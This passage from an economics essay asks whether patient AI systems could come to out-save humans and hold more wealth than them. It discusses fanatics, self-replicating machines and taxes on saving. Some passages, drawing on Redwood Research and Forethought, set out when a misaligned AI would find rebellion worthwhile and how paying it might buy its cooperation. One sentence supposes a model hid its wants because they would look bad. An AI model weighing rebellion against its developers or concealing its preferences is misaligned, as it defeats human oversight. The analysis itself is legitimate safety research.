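Crawford starts with a population in which 1% of people care about the long run and have values like Christiano's. If this group spreads at a rate of 1.5 and everyone else is short-sighted and spreads at a rate of 1, the group makes up 60% of the population after ten years. He then adds a group of fanatics, who also care about the distant future but want something horrible. They start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. Christiano's group now peaks at just over 20% and then declines, while the fanatics keep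 growing.

Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead forever, but argues that nobody knows which patient group would grow fastest over the long run. People with good values may reason better and cooperate more easily, but fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence opponents, and their movements have often spread quickly in times of fear.

Recruits would add less to a movement's wealth under full automation than they do today, because they would bring no wages. They could still bring votes and weapons. A fanatic who inherited a fortune and never spent it would be hard to outgrow, even if he had few followers. His wealth would count as human in the retained fraction, though many people might prefer that an AI with modest wants owned it.

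Savers could preserve the human share without taking it over. In a passage that Wei Dai quotes under the strategy-stealing post, Christiano suggests considering only people's long-term preferences. A person can be short-sighted about most things and patient about a few. So everyone could put 5% of their wealth into a fund that spends 0.5% of its assets a year, and spend 4% of the rest each year. The patient 5% of human wealth would then be spread across everyone instead of belonging to a few devoted savers.

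The totals in the table would be the same, but the wealth left in year 200 would belong to everyone's heirs. Nobody would have to live austerely, because at a 5% return the account that people spend from would still grow by 1% a year. The difficulty is that every owner in every generation would have to leave the fund alone, whereas a few devoted savers might do so without being told.

### Ends that can't wait

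Shulman's settlers can grow first and spend later because their goal can still be achieved later. A nation that wants to reach Mars before its rival can't delay the trip indefinitely, because its goal becomes impossible once the rival lands.

In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai gives urgency as an example of how people could match an AI's influence and still not get most of what they really want, because influence that arrives too late isn't worth much.

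Meeting one deadline costs humans little in the long run. Suppose they put 30% of their wealth into a project that is then worth 30% of what it cost, so they lose 21% of their wealth. If they started with 99% of all wealth and consumed nothing else, the AI's share would rise from 1% to about 1.3% and stay there. But if humans took on a project of this size every 30 years, once a generation, they would in effect consume about 0.8% of their wealth a year, and the AI would catch up after 585 years. With a project every decade, it would catch up after 195 years.

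So people can afford goals with deadlines if those goals are rare. Unfortunately, the wish to see something in one's own lifetime recurs in each generation.

### Scruples about getting rich

Scruples can lower humans' returns. A fund that refuses to sell surveillance equipment to dictators, or to build power stations that poison people nearby, may earn 9% where an investor without these scruples earns 10%. The fund has consumed nothing, and its retained fractions are unaffected, but the lost percentage point still adds directly to the gap.

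Crawford expects people who care about the long run in the right way to be especially hesitant. They know they might be wrong about the consequences of a drastic act and about which values they would endorse after more thought, and they take the scale of a possible disaster seriously. He thinks this hesitancy could leave them with less influence than short-sighted people, who may reshape institutions for their own benefit without worrying about the next century.

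Hesitation of this kind need not be expensive, though. A donor who isn't sure whether to back a risky technology can leave her money in ordinary shares while she thinks. If she kept it in cash that earned nothing, after five years she would have only 37% of what she could have had at a 20% return. Some scruples may even raise returns, because people prefer to do business with someone they trust.

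### What competition does to the competitors

A group that keeps all its resources may still lose its purpose. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. The historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people. They therefore tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

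Competition can also change what the competitors want. Assadi imagines digital minds that can easily be copied and modified. The versions that work hardest would multiply, and goals that didn't help them compete might disappear, as the hind feet of whales did. The same could happen to the owners of a settlement fleet. They begin by wanting happy people around distant stars, but at each stage they drop whatever slows them down, eventually including the happy people. By the usual test they have retained everything, but the remaining owners want to use the fleet only to make more ships.

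According to Assadi, three things could stop this: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. Someone who thinks that all three are necessary to rule out before such a future becomes certain can work out a lower bound on its probability. For example, suppose there is a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50% chance that defence doesn't become strong enough after both have failed. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least

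$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 21\%$$

if humanity doesn't go extinct or lose control to AI first. These numbers are only an illustration, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate.

A strong defence is the most useful of the three for people with expansive ends, because it would let them compete now and enjoy the results once they were safe. Assadi doubts that we can take this for granted, since people might have to give up present consumption for benefits far in the future. One danger of world government is that it could become a tyranny with no outside rival to expose its failures.

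Some evidence points the other way. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi thinks this probably makes those countries less competitive, yet they haven't disappeared. But Assadi warns that rapid technological change may be protecting uncompetitive habits today. If technology stopped changing, competition would have time to eliminate them.

### Making paperclips is consumption too

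The pessimistic argument usually assumes the AI has a consumption rate of zero. This is odd, because the best-known story about a dangerous AI is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which people tell an AI to produce paperclips and it takes over the world's resources to produce as many as it can.

Paperclips are about as bad an investment as feasts by the test used for human spending. Nobody needs a trillion paperclips, and melting them down would cost more than the steel was worth. An AI that spent 4% of its wealth on them each year would fall behind a patient human, just as a household that spent 4% on feasts would.

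How much an AI uses up depends on the shape of its desire for paperclips, as well as on how many it wants.

| What the AI wants | What it uses up | What happens to the human share |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible, no matter when | Nothing until growth ends | Falls at the full rate of human consumption |
| More paperclips each year as it gets richer | A steady fraction of its wealth | Falls only if humans use up a larger fraction |
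| A fixed number each year | A fixed sum, which soon becomes trivial | Depends on what the AI does with the rest of its wealth |

Only the first kind of AI has a reason to wait and keep growing until the end. The third has a *satiable* desire, meaning that beyond some point more resources add nothing. It could set aside enough to pay for its paperclips and lose interest in getting richer. But it might keep accumulating wealth to protect its supply, and would then be as formidable a saver as the first.

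Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some desires AI systems acquire by accident may be satiable. An AI might want a high score on each task, for example, and not care what happens to its score afterwards. Its developers could give it the high score as long as they didn't catch it doing anything dangerous. The essay compares this to hunger, which makes people lie and steal when they can't get food honestly but is harmless when they can.

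Under the bargain, an AI that gets 99% of what it wants by cooperating, and thinks there is a 90% chance that its developers will keep their word, should rebel only if it sees at least an 89% chance of success. Desires for lasting influence, or for rewards that bring power later, would take a lot to satisfy. If an AI has mostly satiable desires and one ambitious one, satisfying the others could also leave the ambitious one to drive its behavior. According to the essay, the bargain is unlikely to hold once such AI systems are vastly more powerful than humanity.

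Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that an AI that dislikes risk enough could be paid very little to cooperate. Even an AI with the wrong goals might accept something like 10 cents a day, because rebellion could fail. Paying a billion such systems would cost $36.5 billion a year. Very cautious AI systems would probably also invest cautiously and lose ground to bolder savers.

There is little direct evidence about how patient a real AI would be. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments in which language models made choices about risk and time much as a textbook economic agent would, but also work that questions whether the models have stable preferences. Redwood Research's essay describes offering Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model mostly denied having such wants. It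 may have been right, or it may have guessed that wanting things would look bad.

Even if most AI systems turned out to be satiable or spendthrift, this would help humans less than expected, because average spending rates are misleading for AIs as well as for humans. Suppose that all humans, and the AIs that own nine tenths of AI wealth, use up 4% of their wealth a year, while a single patient AI owns the other tenth and uses up nothing. AI wealth would then match human wealth after 172 years. If every AI were patient, it would take 115 years, so the other AIs' spending delays parity by only 57 years.

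In the long run, the contest is between the most patient humans and the most patient AI systems. If humans with expansive ends start with 5% of human wealth and use up 0.5% a year, and the patient AI starts with a tenth of AI wealth, they reach parity after about 780 years. The remaining gap of half a percentage point a year is small, but it is enough for the AI to end up with more.

### Machines that make more machines

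An AI can behave like a perfect saver without wanting anything in particular. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy where software divides a firm's output between consumption goods for people and new machines that run the same software. In the efficient arrangement, each machine makes exactly one replacement and people get everything else. Then a small error in the code produces a machine that makes slightly more than one copy of itself.

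Self-promoting machines do no lasting harm if buyers can read their software perfectly. Their price falls, firms use fewer of them, and they die out. But if buyers see only a noisy signal of what each machine does, however accurate, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and humans consume nothing.

This is because small errors are disproportionately hard to catch. Suppose a machine that makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ too many copies gains an advantage of $\varepsilon$ and incurs a market penalty of $10\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.4, twice the advantage, and the machine dies out. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the penalty is 0.001, a tenth of the advantage, and the machine spreads. Once that machine is the norm, one that makes slightly more copies can spread in the same way.

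Total output can rise while this happens. Suppose that $H$ units of machinery, which wear out every period, produce $4H/(1+H)$ units of output from a fixed supply of electricity. The efficient economy has one unit of machinery and produces two units of output, one to replace the machinery and one for people. The stable outcome has three units of machinery and produces three units of output. That is 50% more output, but all of it goes to replacing the machinery, so everybody starves.

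In the basic setup, people own all the firms and all the electricity, so the formula for shares puts the human share of wealth at 100%. The formula does not reflect that people have lost control of what their property produces.

Ely and Szentes ask what market prices can achieve by themselves, so their result shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Real governments could inspect the machines or switch them off when shops began to empty. But the result does weaken the hope that AI systems will consume as much as humans do. If machines can copy themselves with small errors, competition tends to produce the ones that leave the least for anybody else.

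### Taxing savers and making people spend

Governments could try to close the gap by changing what savers are allowed to keep. Christiano has suggested taxing savers. Trammell and Patel discuss a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, and a minimum that rich individuals would have to spend each year. They are addressing inequality between people, not competition with AI. Each policy needs a definition of consumption, and much depends on whether that definition includes projects such as a Mars programme.

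In this example, a woman with a fortune of 1,000 earns a 10% return and spends all 100 on a Mars city worth 30% of what it cost. An AI with the same fortune spends its 100 on data centres that keep their full value. The table shows what each would owe under a 20% tax on saving, a 20% tax on consumption, and a rule that anyone who consumes less than 5% of their wealth must pay the difference.

| Policy | Mars is consumption, because she wants it for itself | Mars is investment, because a company builds it | Only the 70 used up is consumption | The AI |
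|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on saving | 0 | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| Tax on consumption | 20 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Spending minimum | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50, or 0 if the rule covers only individuals |

If motives decide what counts as consumption, she can avoid the tax on saving by sincerely wanting a city on Mars for its own sake. But anyone could claim to value an index fund in the same way, and an AI could claim to value its data centres. If the national accounts decide, her spending on the city counts as saving, and she loses half her Mars budget to the tax even though she has spent the money. Counting only what she uses up avoids both problems, but someone then has to estimate what the city is worth. She would have a reason to understate its value under a tax on saving and to overstate it under a tax on consumption.

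The spending minimum could reduce the human share the most. Trammell and Patel compare it to a 100% tax on saving above some level. It is a reasonable way to stop one family from outgrowing all the others, but if it applied only to individuals, it would force the most patient humans to spend while exempting AI-run companies. In the earlier example, the humans with expansive ends used up 0.5% of their wealth a year. If they had to use up 5% instead, parity would come after 114 years rather than 320.

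The same rule would protect humans if it also applied to AI systems. An AI that had to use up 5% of its wealth a year making paperclips could no longer outgrow people who used up 4%.

A flat consumption tax does little to widen or close the gap. Trammell and Patel point out that it doesn't discourage saving, because it takes the same fraction whenever people consume. When humans pay it and humans receive the proceeds, total human wealth is unchanged, and an AI that consumes nothing owes nothing. In principle the AI would pay eventually, when it spent its fortune on making paperclips. But Trammell and Patel worry that if the state couldn't commit to maintaining the tax rate, the rich would postpone consumption until it fell. A patient AI could wait until no state was strong enough to collect the tax.

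Korinek and Lockwood (2026) similarly find that a consumption tax could pay for government while AI merely replaces human workers, but may become inadequate once autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of resources themselves. They treat taxing such systems as a harvesting problem, in which the best tax rate depends on how heavily humans discount the future.

A fishery is the textbook example of such a problem. Suppose the fish stock grows by 20% a year when it is small, and more slowly as it approaches its maximum. Owners who discount the future at 2% a year should keep the stock at 45% of the maximum and catch 11% of it annually. At a discount rate of 10%, they should let it fall to 25% of the maximum and catch 15% of it annually. The patient owners eventually catch about a third more fish every year. Humans who taxed AI systems impatiently would likewise take a larger fraction of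 a smaller stock.

Of the three policies, only a tax on saving takes money from a patient AI under every definition in the table. It also takes money from patient humans, who may own most of the human share by then, and gives it to people who will probably spend it sooner. A government could exempt patient humans, but would have to work out which companies humans really controlled.

Savers could also avoid a tax on saving by moving their capital. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who splits her capital equally between two countries, one of which then raises its tax. If she sends all new investment to the other, they calculate that her holdings there would double in about a decade at a 5% return, and in a year or less at 100%. They add that capital may one day be productive in international waters and outer space, where no country has jurisdiction. A tax on saving could therefore give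 both people and AI systems a new reason to build on Mars.
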